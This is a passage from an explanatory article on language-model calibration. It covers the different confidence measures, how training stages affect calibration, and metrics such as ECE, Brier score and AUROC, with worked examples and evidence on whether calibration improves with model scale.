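# Whether language models can be trained to be calibrated independently of their capability and scale

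## What calibration means for a language model

Calibration is the match between a predictor's confidence and how often it is right. Statisticians and weather forecasters used the idea long before anyone applied it to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. A language model that answers a thousand questions with 80% confidence is calibrated if about 800 of the answers are correct. Researchers disagree about what makes a model calibrated. Calibration might come with scale, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the amount of training data and computation. It might depend on what the training rewards, or developers might be able to train it as a separate skill in a model of any size.

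Whether calibration can be trained independently of scale matters most for small, cheap models. If calibration needs scale, nobody can rely on a small model's confidence as a warning that its answer is doubtful. If developers can train it, they can fix the problem without paying for a larger model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a cascade, in which a cheap model handles every case first and passes it to an expensive one when its confidence is low. An overconfident cheap model keeps hard cases it should pass on, and an underconfident one wastes the expensive model on easy cases. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistant models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, give near-maximum values more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

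Developers of large models publish little about this either. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. They argue that calibration matters because two models that are both right 90% of the time can differ greatly in usefulness, since only a calibrated one indicates which answers should be checked.

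Consider a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days. If rain falls on about seventy of them, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. If it falls on only fifty, the forecaster was overconfident, and if it falls on ninety, underconfident. Full calibration requires the same match at every level the forecaster uses:

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every value of *p*.

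Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, about thirty should be dry, so a single day can't show whether the forecaster is calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer, and gets 70% of them right, is perfectly calibrated even though its confidence gives no clue to which answers are wrong. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers, where 0 is perfect.

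### Three kinds of confidence

A forecaster announces one number. A language model offers at least three that could count as its confidence, and they come from different places. The question "Who was the third president of the United States?", which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use as an example, shows how they differ. (The answer is Thomas Jefferson. The probabilities below are invented, except where a source is named.)

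Token confidence comes straight from the model's machinery. A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the question arrives with lettered options and Jefferson is option B. If the model puts a probability of 0.70 on "B", its token confidence is 70%. Kadavath and colleagues favour this format because each option comes down to a single token. Without options, the experimenter has to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer:

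p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎),

where x is the question and yₜ is the answer's token number t. If "Thomas" gets 0.50 and "Jefferson" after it gets 0.98, the product is 0.49. Longer answers score lower simply because they have more factors, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.70. That choice alone moves the model's confidence by twenty points. There is also a problem that no averaging removes: "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson" and "It was Jefferson" are one answer, yet they split the probability between them.

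Sampled confidence does not depend on how an answer is worded. The experimenter asks the same question repeatedly, with the model picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. One of Kadavath and colleagues' sample prompts lists five attempts at the question: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson, George Washington. Two of the five are Jefferson, so the sampled confidence is 40%. Five answers give only a crude estimate, but larger samples take more computation. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew fifty answers to each question and used a second language model to sort them by meaning when they were not simple mathematical results.

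Stated confidence is a number that the model writes out. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes measuring it on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, by asking each model for its best guess and a percentage. A reply might read "Thomas Jefferson, 95%". Ordinary users see only this kind of confidence. The "95%" is generated text like the rest of the reply, so it may not match the 70% from the token probabilities or the 40% from the repeated attempts.

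A model can therefore be well calibrated in one kind of confidence and badly calibrated in another. In OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the percentages the model stated were too high. But when OpenAI asked it each question a hundred times, the frequency of an answer roughly matched the chance that the answer was right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar split, with an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token confidence. This comparison favours token confidence a little, because the researchers had first corrected the token probabilities to fit the models' actual accuracy. But token confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, which the correction could not affect.

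Other comparisons have had the opposite result. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than sampled confidence in models trained on human feedback. Since the two measures can differ within the same model, a paper that finds small models very poor at stating their confidence does not directly contradict one that finds their sampled confidence very well calibrated.

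Some of the disagreement comes from how token confidence is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, giving twenty settings. They kept each model's answers, stated confidence and grades fixed, and changed only the text placed before an answer when they measured its token probability. The average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The models were underconfident in eighteen of the twenty settings by the first measurement and overconfident in all twenty by the second. In eight settings, the change also reversed whether stated or token confidence had the lower ECE. A claim that one kind is better calibrated than the other is therefore hard to interpret without the prompts.

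### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages with different objectives. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the usual sequence, in which the model first learns to predict the next token in documents and post-training then turns it into an assistant. Researchers call the model from the first stage a base model.

Pretraining, or next-token prediction, trains a model to put high probability on the token that actually comes next. The cross-entropy loss for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This loss is about 0.1 if the probability was 0.9 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01, so it penalizes confident errors heavily.

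Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same loss as pretraining to train the model to reproduce example responses. Training on human preferences usually follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model earns reward for responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the second model and trains the language model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

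Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a final answer that can be verified as correct, such as a number that matches the solution to a mathematics problem. In its plain form, the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model gives every time, and expressing doubt adds nothing to the reward.

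Nakkiran and colleagues distinguish these training methods by their objectives. Pretraining and SFT use cross-entropy, which depends directly on the probabilities a model assigns. RLHF, DPO and RLVR use other objectives. Their proposed theory gives no reason to expect calibration from these other objectives, though it does not rule it out.

### What "trained separately" can mean

The claim that developers can train calibration independently of capability could mean at least three things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

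In the narrowest sense, calibration is independent of capability if a model's confidence can change while its answers stay the same. The simplest method is to adjust the temperature, a constant by which the experimenter divides the model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities. With a temperature of 2.5, a split of 95 to 5 between two options becomes roughly 76 to 24. The top option doesn't change, so a model that always gives its top option gives the same answers as before. Kadavath and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature largely repaired an RLHF-trained model's calibration on several tests.

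A more ambitious version trains a separate predictor. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) presents CoCal, in which a small add-on learns to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct, using the model's attempts during RLVR and the checker's verdicts on them. The add-on does not affect the model's training or its answers, so this is the easiest sense of independence to satisfy.

A stronger reading is that one model can learn to be both accurate and calibrated without either goal interfering with the other. Calibration training then changes the same parameters that produce the answers, so it could reduce accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, RLCR, which combines a reward for accuracy with a reward for calibrated confidence after each answer. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training on Llama-3-8B, an open model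 with 8 billion parameters, maintained or slightly improved the quality of its answers. Many wrong answers went from high to low confidence, while confidence in right answers changed less.

The remaining reading is that a weak model can be as well calibrated as a strong one. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) supports this with tests of five model configurations on three datasets. Accuracy rose with size, but the reliability of the models' confidence did not, and on each dataset a less accurate model had the most reliable confidence. However, the reliability measure was based on ranking, so it mainly tests whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, rather than whether the percentages are correct.

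*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the ECE of stated confidence, the usual measure of calibration, fell as models grew. But the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on every task. Larger models expressed no more doubt than small ones, and their ECE fell because their accuracy rose towards a level of confidence that hardly changed. Much of the dispute is over whether this counts as calibration improving with scale.

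Weak models can also be as well calibrated as strong ones without being trained for calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the sampled confidence of base models was well calibrated even below one billion parameters. If that result holds up, this kind of calibration is independent of scale but still depends on how a model was trained.

The literature contains three views about where calibration comes from. On the scale view, calibration improves as models become larger and more capable. Kadavath and colleagues supply the classic evidence for this. On the objective view, training on cross-entropy produces calibration in models of any size, and later training stages with other rewards can break it. Nakkiran and colleagues have worked out this view in the most detail. On the separate-skill view, developers can train calibrated confidence directly, in weak models as well as strong ones,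 without giving up accuracy.

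## How calibration is measured and how it differs from accuracy

Much of the evidence about where calibration comes from is based on differences in a single score, but some common scores don't measure calibration alone. They improve whenever a model gets more questions right, even if its confidence matches its accuracy no better than before. Three hypothetical models show what affects each score. Each model answers 100 questions and states its confidence in every answer.

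- Model A gets 60 right and gives 60% confidence every time.
- Model B also gets 60 right. It gives 90% on 50 of the questions, where it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, where it gets 15 right.
- Model C gets 90 right and gives 99% every time.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. Model A has one point on the diagonal, at 60%, and Model B has two, at 30% and 90%. Model C's only point is below the diagonal, at 99% confidence and 90% accuracy. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces these diagrams to tables that meteorologists were compiling by 1920.

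Models give many different confidence values, so researchers usually sort the answers into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared two image classifiers this way. The confidence of a 5-layer network designed in 1998 closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

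A plain reliability diagram doesn't show how many answers are in each bin, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a large gap may come from only a few answers. Nakkiran and colleagues address this by drawing two histograms under the curve, one of the confidence in right answers and one of the confidence in wrong answers. Unlike the curve, the histograms also show whether the model's confidence helps tell right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't if the two histograms have the same shape, as they do for Model A, where both are a single spike at 60%.

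### Expected calibration error

ECE reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Most researchers use 10 or 15 bins of equal width. For Model B the sum is

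(50/100) × |0.90 − 0.90| + (50/100) × |0.30 − 0.30| = 0.

Model A also has an ECE of 0. Model C, the most accurate of the three, is the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 0.09. ECE also can't distinguish A from B, although only B's confidence shows a user which half of its answers to check.

Researchers often report one or two related measures alongside ECE. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin instead of the average, and Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, considers it particularly important in high-risk uses. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models, adds a signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy. This gap is positive for an overconfident model (+0.09 for Model C) and negative for an underconfident one. It can also be zero for a badly calibrated model if overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others.

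The same cancelling happens inside the bins of ECE. Suppose a model gives 62% confidence on 50 questions and gets 20 right, and gives 68% on another 50 and gets 45 right. With a single bin from 60% to 70%, average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so ECE is 0. With a bin for each value, both gaps are 22 points and ECE is 0.22. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, given unlimited data, binning can hide error in this way but never add any. They took an image classifier that they had already recalibrated and measured its error with different numbers of bins. Fifteen bins suggested an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true figure was at least twice that. (They used a squared version of the measure here, and found the same pattern with ECE itself.)

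Using more bins shows calibration in finer detail, but each bin then holds fewer answers, so chance has more effect on the result. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% confidence on ten answers that share a bin. It gets exactly seven right only about 27% of the time, and its accuracy differs from 70% by about 11 points on average. With 1,000 answers, the average difference is about one point. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling.

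Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias in ECE by simulating a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins each time. The model's true ECE was zero, but the measured values were consistently large. With limited data, measured ECE can be too high or too low, and they found the bias most severe for perfectly calibrated models. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for a squared version of ECE, the bias never disappears completely, though it becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers.

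Part of the remedy is to put the same number of answers in each bin. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of language models that process audio, does this because equal-width bins can end up nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave less biased estimates. They also proposed ECE-sweep, a method that keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. Across ten image classifiers, ECE-sweep picked the best recalibration method seven times, while ordinary ECE did so three times. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its measurements of language models.

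The choice of bins matters more when the differences in ECE are small. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed the ECE of two language models on multiple-choice questions in many languages, using 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins. With 10 or more bins, Llama 3's ECE outside English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%, a variation too small to change the conclusion that the model is poorly calibrated there. But the choice of bins could easily reverse a comparison between ECEs of 3% and 5% on a few hundred questions.

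### Sudden jumps, and SmoothECE

ECE can also change drastically when a model's confidence hardly changes. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that translates easily to question answering. Suppose a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, and gives 50% confidence on all of them. Its ECE is 0. If it instead gives 50.1% on the questions it gets right and 49.9% on the rest, its ECE rises to 0.499, because every answer at 50.1% is right and every answer at 49.9% is wrong. Measured with ten equal bins, the ECE is also 0.499, because a boundary at 50% separates the two groups. With fifteen equal bins, both groups fall into the middle one, and the measured ECE is still 0.

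Chidambaram and colleagues doubt that such jumps cause much trouble in practice. They compared ordinary ECE with a smoothed version that can't jump, using standard image classifiers, and the two were nearly identical. They also proved that, for a finite set of inputs, ECE can jump only where a model gives exactly the same confidence to different inputs. It isn't clear that the image classifier result extends to language models' stated confidence, because language models constantly give different answers the same round number, such as 95%.

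SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed, does away with bins. At each confidence level t, it averages the difference between outcome and confidence over all the answers, giving the most weight to answers whose confidence is close to t. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages across all levels:

smECE(σ) = ∫ | (1/n) Σᵢ K(t, qᵢ)(yᵢ − qᵢ) | dt

Here qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and K is a bell-shaped weight of width σ. The score depends on σ. Widening the bell never raises the score, so it equals σ at only one width. Błasiok and Nakkiran use that width, so researchers don't have to choose one as they would have to choose bins.

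The justification comes from *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), which defines a model's distance from calibration as its distance from the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. In the example above, moving every confidence by a tenth of a percentage point would give perfect calibration, so the distance is tiny. Błasiok and Nakkiran proved that SmoothECE lies between half this distance and twice its square root, so it is small whenever the distance is small. In the example, SmoothECE is about 0.02. For Models A, B and C, it has the same values as ECE, which are 0, 0 and 0.09.

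SmoothECE still can't distinguish A from B. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found SmoothECE's diagrams less helpful for choosing between two recalibration methods because they don't show sharpness, which is roughly how much information the confidence carries. For stated confidence, a simpler option is to give each distinct value its own bin. Błasiok and Nakkiran note that this can be reasonable when a predictor uses only a few values, as Finnish rain forecasters did with multiples of 10%.

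### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 for weather forecasts. It needs no bins, because it compares each confidence directly with the outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Each of Model A's 60 right answers scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each of its 40 wrong answers scores 0.6² = 0.36, for an average of 0.24. Model B's scores total 45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 + 15 × 0.49 + 35 × 0.09 = 15, for an average of 0.15. Model C's total 90 × 0.0001 + 10 × 0.9801 = 9.81, for an average of about 0.098. Model C has the best Brier score even though it is the only miscalibrated model of the three.

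A standard decomposition explains this. Group the answers by confidence, and let qₖ be the confidence in group k, aₖ the accuracy in that group, nₖ the number of answers in it, and a the accuracy over all n answers. Then

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where

- reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / n)(qₖ − aₖ)²
- resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / n)(aₖ − a)²
- uncertainty = a(1 − a).

Reliability is a squared version of calibration error, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution is higher when accuracy differs more between the groups, which is what makes confidence informative. Uncertainty depends on accuracy alone. (The split is exact if every answer in a group has the same confidence, and only approximate with wide bins.)

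| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | 90% | 0.09 | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0981 |

Model B has a better Brier score than Model A because it has resolution. Model C scores better than both because it is right more often, which cuts the uncertainty term from 0.24 to 0.09, while its calibration error adds less than 0.01 to its score. A better Brier score may therefore reflect better calibration, more informative confidence, higher accuracy, or a mix of these.

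The uncertainty term is small when nearly all the answers are wrong, just as it is when nearly all are right. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, at 0.42, yet its Brier score there, 0.20, was the second best outside English. The paper links this to a collapse in the model's ability in Chinese. The decomposition suggests that because the model was almost never right, the uncertainty term was small enough to keep the Brier score low despite the large calibration error. The paper advises against interpreting calibration scores where accuracy is no better than chance.

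### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score's main advantage is that a model can't improve it by misreporting its confidence. A scoring rule is proper if the best expected score comes from stating the true probability. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p, so stating the true probability is the unique best choice.

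Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper, meaning that stating the true probability does not give the best expected score. One example is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, without squaring. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.42, but stating 100% gives only 0.30, so the score rewards exaggeration. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is proper. It has the same form as the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining, which is one reason to expect pretraining to produce some calibration.

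ECE isn't a proper scoring rule either. If Model B gave 60% on every question instead of 90% on some and 30% on others, its confidence would no longer show which answers were more doubtful. Its ECE would still be 0, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.15 to 0.24.

The proof above takes the answer as given, but a language model also chooses its answer. A model could answer every question with deliberate nonsense, state 0% confidence, and get a perfect Brier score and a perfect ECE. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025), which introduced RLCR, builds a training reward from the Brier score and rules out this strategy by also rewarding correct answers.

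### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. This equals the area under a curve that plots, for every confidence threshold, the share of right answers above the threshold against the share of wrong answers above it.

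Model B has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 30% in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of these pairs. The two are tied in another 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750, and each tie counts as half. Model B's AUROC is therefore (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81. Models A and C each give all their answers the same confidence, so every pair is a tie and both have an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

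AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If Model B gave 20% instead of 90% and 10% instead of 30%, its AUROC would still be 0.81, but its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.45. Recalibration that preserves this order can therefore reduce ECE but can't improve AUROC. A paper can truthfully report, based on a high AUROC, that a model "knows what it doesn't know" even when every percentage the model gives is wrong.

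### The arithmetic link between accuracy and ECE

If a model gives the same confidence c every time, all its answers fall into one bin, and ECE is simply the difference between c and its accuracy. For a model that always gives 100%,

ECE = 1 − accuracy.

If a model always reports 100% confidence, raising its accuracy from 60% to 90% lowers its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.40 to 0.10, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a model with uniformly high confidence can get a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. At 97% accuracy, a model that always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.03.

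A model's ECE can rise because its accuracy falls, even if its confidence stays the same. Damani and colleagues report what looks like a real case. They used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On HotpotQA, the trained model had an accuracy of 63.0%, an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always gave 100% confidence would get the same other three values, so this one very probably gave 100% almost every time. On six other datasets, its average accuracy was 53.9%, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.46. Its ECE was nine points higher on those datasets because its accuracy was nine points lower, while its confidence seems not to have changed.

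The link doesn't require constant confidence. If a model is overconfident in every bin, all the gaps have the same sign, and the weighted sum simplifies to

ECE = average confidence − accuracy.

If a model is overconfident, each point of accuracy it gains lowers its ECE by a point, unless its average confidence also rises. For an underconfident model, higher accuracy raises ECE instead. This link matters most when comparing models of different sizes, because stated confidence may barely change while accuracy climbs.

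### Risk and coverage

Many applications use a model's confidence only to decide whether to use an answer, check it, or pass the question to a person or a larger model. The usual approach is to set a confidence threshold and have the model abstain below it. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A lower threshold gives more coverage and usually more risk.

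With a threshold of 50%, Model B answers 50 questions and gets 5 wrong, so its coverage is 50% and its risk is 10%. With no threshold, its coverage is 100% and its risk is 40%. A threshold can't reduce Model A's risk in this way, because the model either answers every question at 40% risk or, if the threshold is above 60%, answers none. Model C also answers all or none of the questions, but its risk is 10% when it answers them all, the same as Model B achieves by abstaining on half.

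Researchers sometimes summarise the whole trade-off as the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among its measures beside ECE, SmoothECE and the Brier score. If ties are broken at random, the AURC is 0.40 for Model A, about 0.19 for Model B and 0.10 for Model C. Model C scores best on AURC, as it does on the Brier score, because of its accuracy, even though its confidence can't be used to identify any of its mistakes.

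Like AUROC, AURC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can't detect miscalibration. Calibration matters when someone has to choose the threshold. A user who will tolerate a 10% chance of error on any answer can set Model B's threshold at 90%. If Model B gave confidences of 20% and 10% instead, the same threshold would reject every answer, and the user would need questions with known answers to find a better threshold.

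### Which measure tests which claim

The narrowest claim of independence is that a model's confidence can change while its answers stay the same. Accuracy is then identical before and after the change, so comparing ECE is a fair test, and so is comparing Brier scores, whose uncertainty term stays fixed. But a low ECE alone is easy to achieve. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a constant prediction at the overall rate is perfectly calibrated. Anyone who knows a model's accuracy on a set of questions can therefore bring its ECE there to zero by replacing every confidence with that one number. This would turn Model B into Model A and lower its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.5. AUROC is also more informative than ECE for an add-on such as CoCal, which predicts whether another model's answers are right, because an order-preserving correction can later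 fix its percentages but not a poor ranking.

To test whether one model can learn both accuracy and calibration without either suffering, researchers need to measure the two separately, ideally with AUROC as well. A single Brier score could improve even if one of them got worse. For example, Model C has a better Brier score than Model A (0.098 versus 0.24) but a worse ECE (0.09 versus 0). Training could also improve the Brier score by making a model's confidence much better and its answers slightly worse.

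The hardest claim to test is that a weak model can be as well calibrated as a strong one, because their accuracies differ. If both models are overconfident, the stronger one tends to have a better ECE because it is more accurate. Higher accuracy usually improves the Brier score and AURC as well. It does not automatically improve AUROC, but AUROC measures discrimination, not calibration. Reporting average confidence alongside accuracy helps show whether the models differ in confidence or only in accuracy.

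Weather forecasters use another solution, the Brier skill score, which is 1 − Brier / uncertainty. It compares a forecaster with one who always states the overall rate, so a score of 0 means the forecaster did no better and a negative score means it did worse. Model A scores 0 and Model B scores 0.375. Model C scores −0.09 because it would have done slightly better by giving 90% every time.

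## The case that calibration improves with scale

On the scale view, larger models are better calibrated because they have better internal evidence about what they know. Judging an answer takes some knowledge of the subject. A model that has learned little about early American presidents has little basis for choosing between Jefferson and Monroe. A model that has learned more can put a high probability on Jefferson, and can spread its probability over several options when it hasn't learned the answer to a question.

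Most researchers report that calibration improves with size among models of one family, in question formats that suit those models. Few claim that size guarantees calibration. Since higher accuracy alone can lower ECE, the best evidence that scale improves calibration comes from tests where accuracy hardly rose, or from AUROC.

### Image classifiers

Before large language models, the evidence suggested that larger models were less well calibrated. Guo and colleagues trained ResNet image classifiers on photographs in 100 categories, varying only the number of layers in one series and only the number of filters per layer in another. Expected calibration error (ECE) grew substantially with both.

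Guo and colleagues explain this by what happens late in training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its cross-entropy loss by becoming more confident, and a larger network can do this more. The resulting confidence is too high for new images. In one 110-layer network, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% late in training, but the loss rose because the network's probabilities got worse. Guo and colleagues say they can't claim that size causes the miscalibration.

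Four years later, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the sliding filters that ResNets use. Calibration still tended to worsen with size, but less than in earlier designs. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences between models, and Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture matters a great deal. The earlier result seems to describe one generation of networks better than it describes large networks in general.

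### Multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested four base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on 850 billion tokens. The tests included every multiple-choice task in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests from many contributors, and MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Each question came with lettered options, and the team measured token confidence.

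Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt included five solved examples. The largest model was well calibrated even on LogiQA, whose logic questions are difficult for language models, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to attract false answers.

These results depended heavily on the format. Calibration was worse when a model had to write out an option in full instead of giving its letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy and made calibration much worse, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Giving it twenty solved examples didn't help. Kadavath and colleagues point out that with ordinary options a model only has to compare concrete answers, which is easier than judging whether any of them is right. But when they showed the largest model one answer at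 a time and asked whether it was true or false, the model was again well calibrated, except that it was overconfident at the extremes.

Accuracy also rose with size in these tests, so some of the improvement in ECE may follow arithmetically from the higher accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the BIG Bench tasks. This is weak evidence against the arithmetic explanation, but they compared tasks rather than models, so the result can't show how much of the improvement between 0.8 and 52 billion parameters came from accuracy.

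### A model's judgement of its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues also had each model answer a question freely and then judge its own answer. The prompt for the judgment repeated the question, gave the proposed answer and offered the options "true" and "false". P(True) is their name for the probability the model assigned to "true". This is a harder test, because a model's own wrong answers tend to be ones it rates as plausible.

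Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was badly calibrated. It was usually close to 50%, and on arithmetic the largest model gave nearly all its answers more than 50%, whether they were right or wrong. Adding twenty examples improved calibration a great deal but changed AUROC less. The models could already tell many right answers from wrong ones, and the examples helped them assign suitable probabilities. Showing a model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, particularly with short answers.

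Self-evaluation improved with model size in almost all cases, on tasks including trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more accurate than answers overall, and this difference grew with size.

In a further experiment, models of each size judged answers from models of every size. Small models' answers were always the easiest to judge, so large models have a harder task when they judge their own. Large models still separated their own right and wrong answers better than small models separated theirs, as measured by AUROC. This is some of the strongest support for the idea that larger models have better internal evidence, because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks answers, not on whether its probabilities are calibrated.

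The Brier scores for self-evaluation don't show such a clear trend. The smallest models got almost every programming and mathematics problem wrong, which made a good Brier score easy to get, as it did for Llama 3 in Chinese.

Kadavath and colleagues also tried to predict whether a model could solve a problem from how much its answers varied over repeated attempts. On programming problems, the AUROC of this method fell with model size, because larger models wrote many different programs that were all correct, so varied answers no longer indicated that a model couldn't solve the problem.

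### Training a model to predict whether it knows

In the same study, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would get it right. They call this P(IK), for "I know". They collected 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put the question in the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They then added an output for the prediction and trained the whole model with cross-entropy loss.

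On new trivia questions, the larger models' predictions were very well calibrated, and the smallest models had larger errors. Predictors trained only on trivia also had some success on other kinds of question, and larger ones ranked those questions better, as measured by AUROC. But their probabilities were often poorly calibrated, and usually too low. On Lambada, a test of filling in a missing word in a passage, even the largest model gave uniformly low predictions when trained only on trivia. Its AUROC was 0.61 and its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%. After training on four kinds of task, including Lambada, its AUROC was 0.85 and its Brier score was 0.11.

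P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on questions only it got right and 41% on questions only the other got right. The second model's corresponding averages were 48% and 41%. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have had higher averages on the same group of questions. The differences are small, though, so general difficulty may account for much of what P(IK) measures.

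The predictions also changed with information in the prompt. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. It gave 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although its P(IK) training had included only questions without accompanying text.

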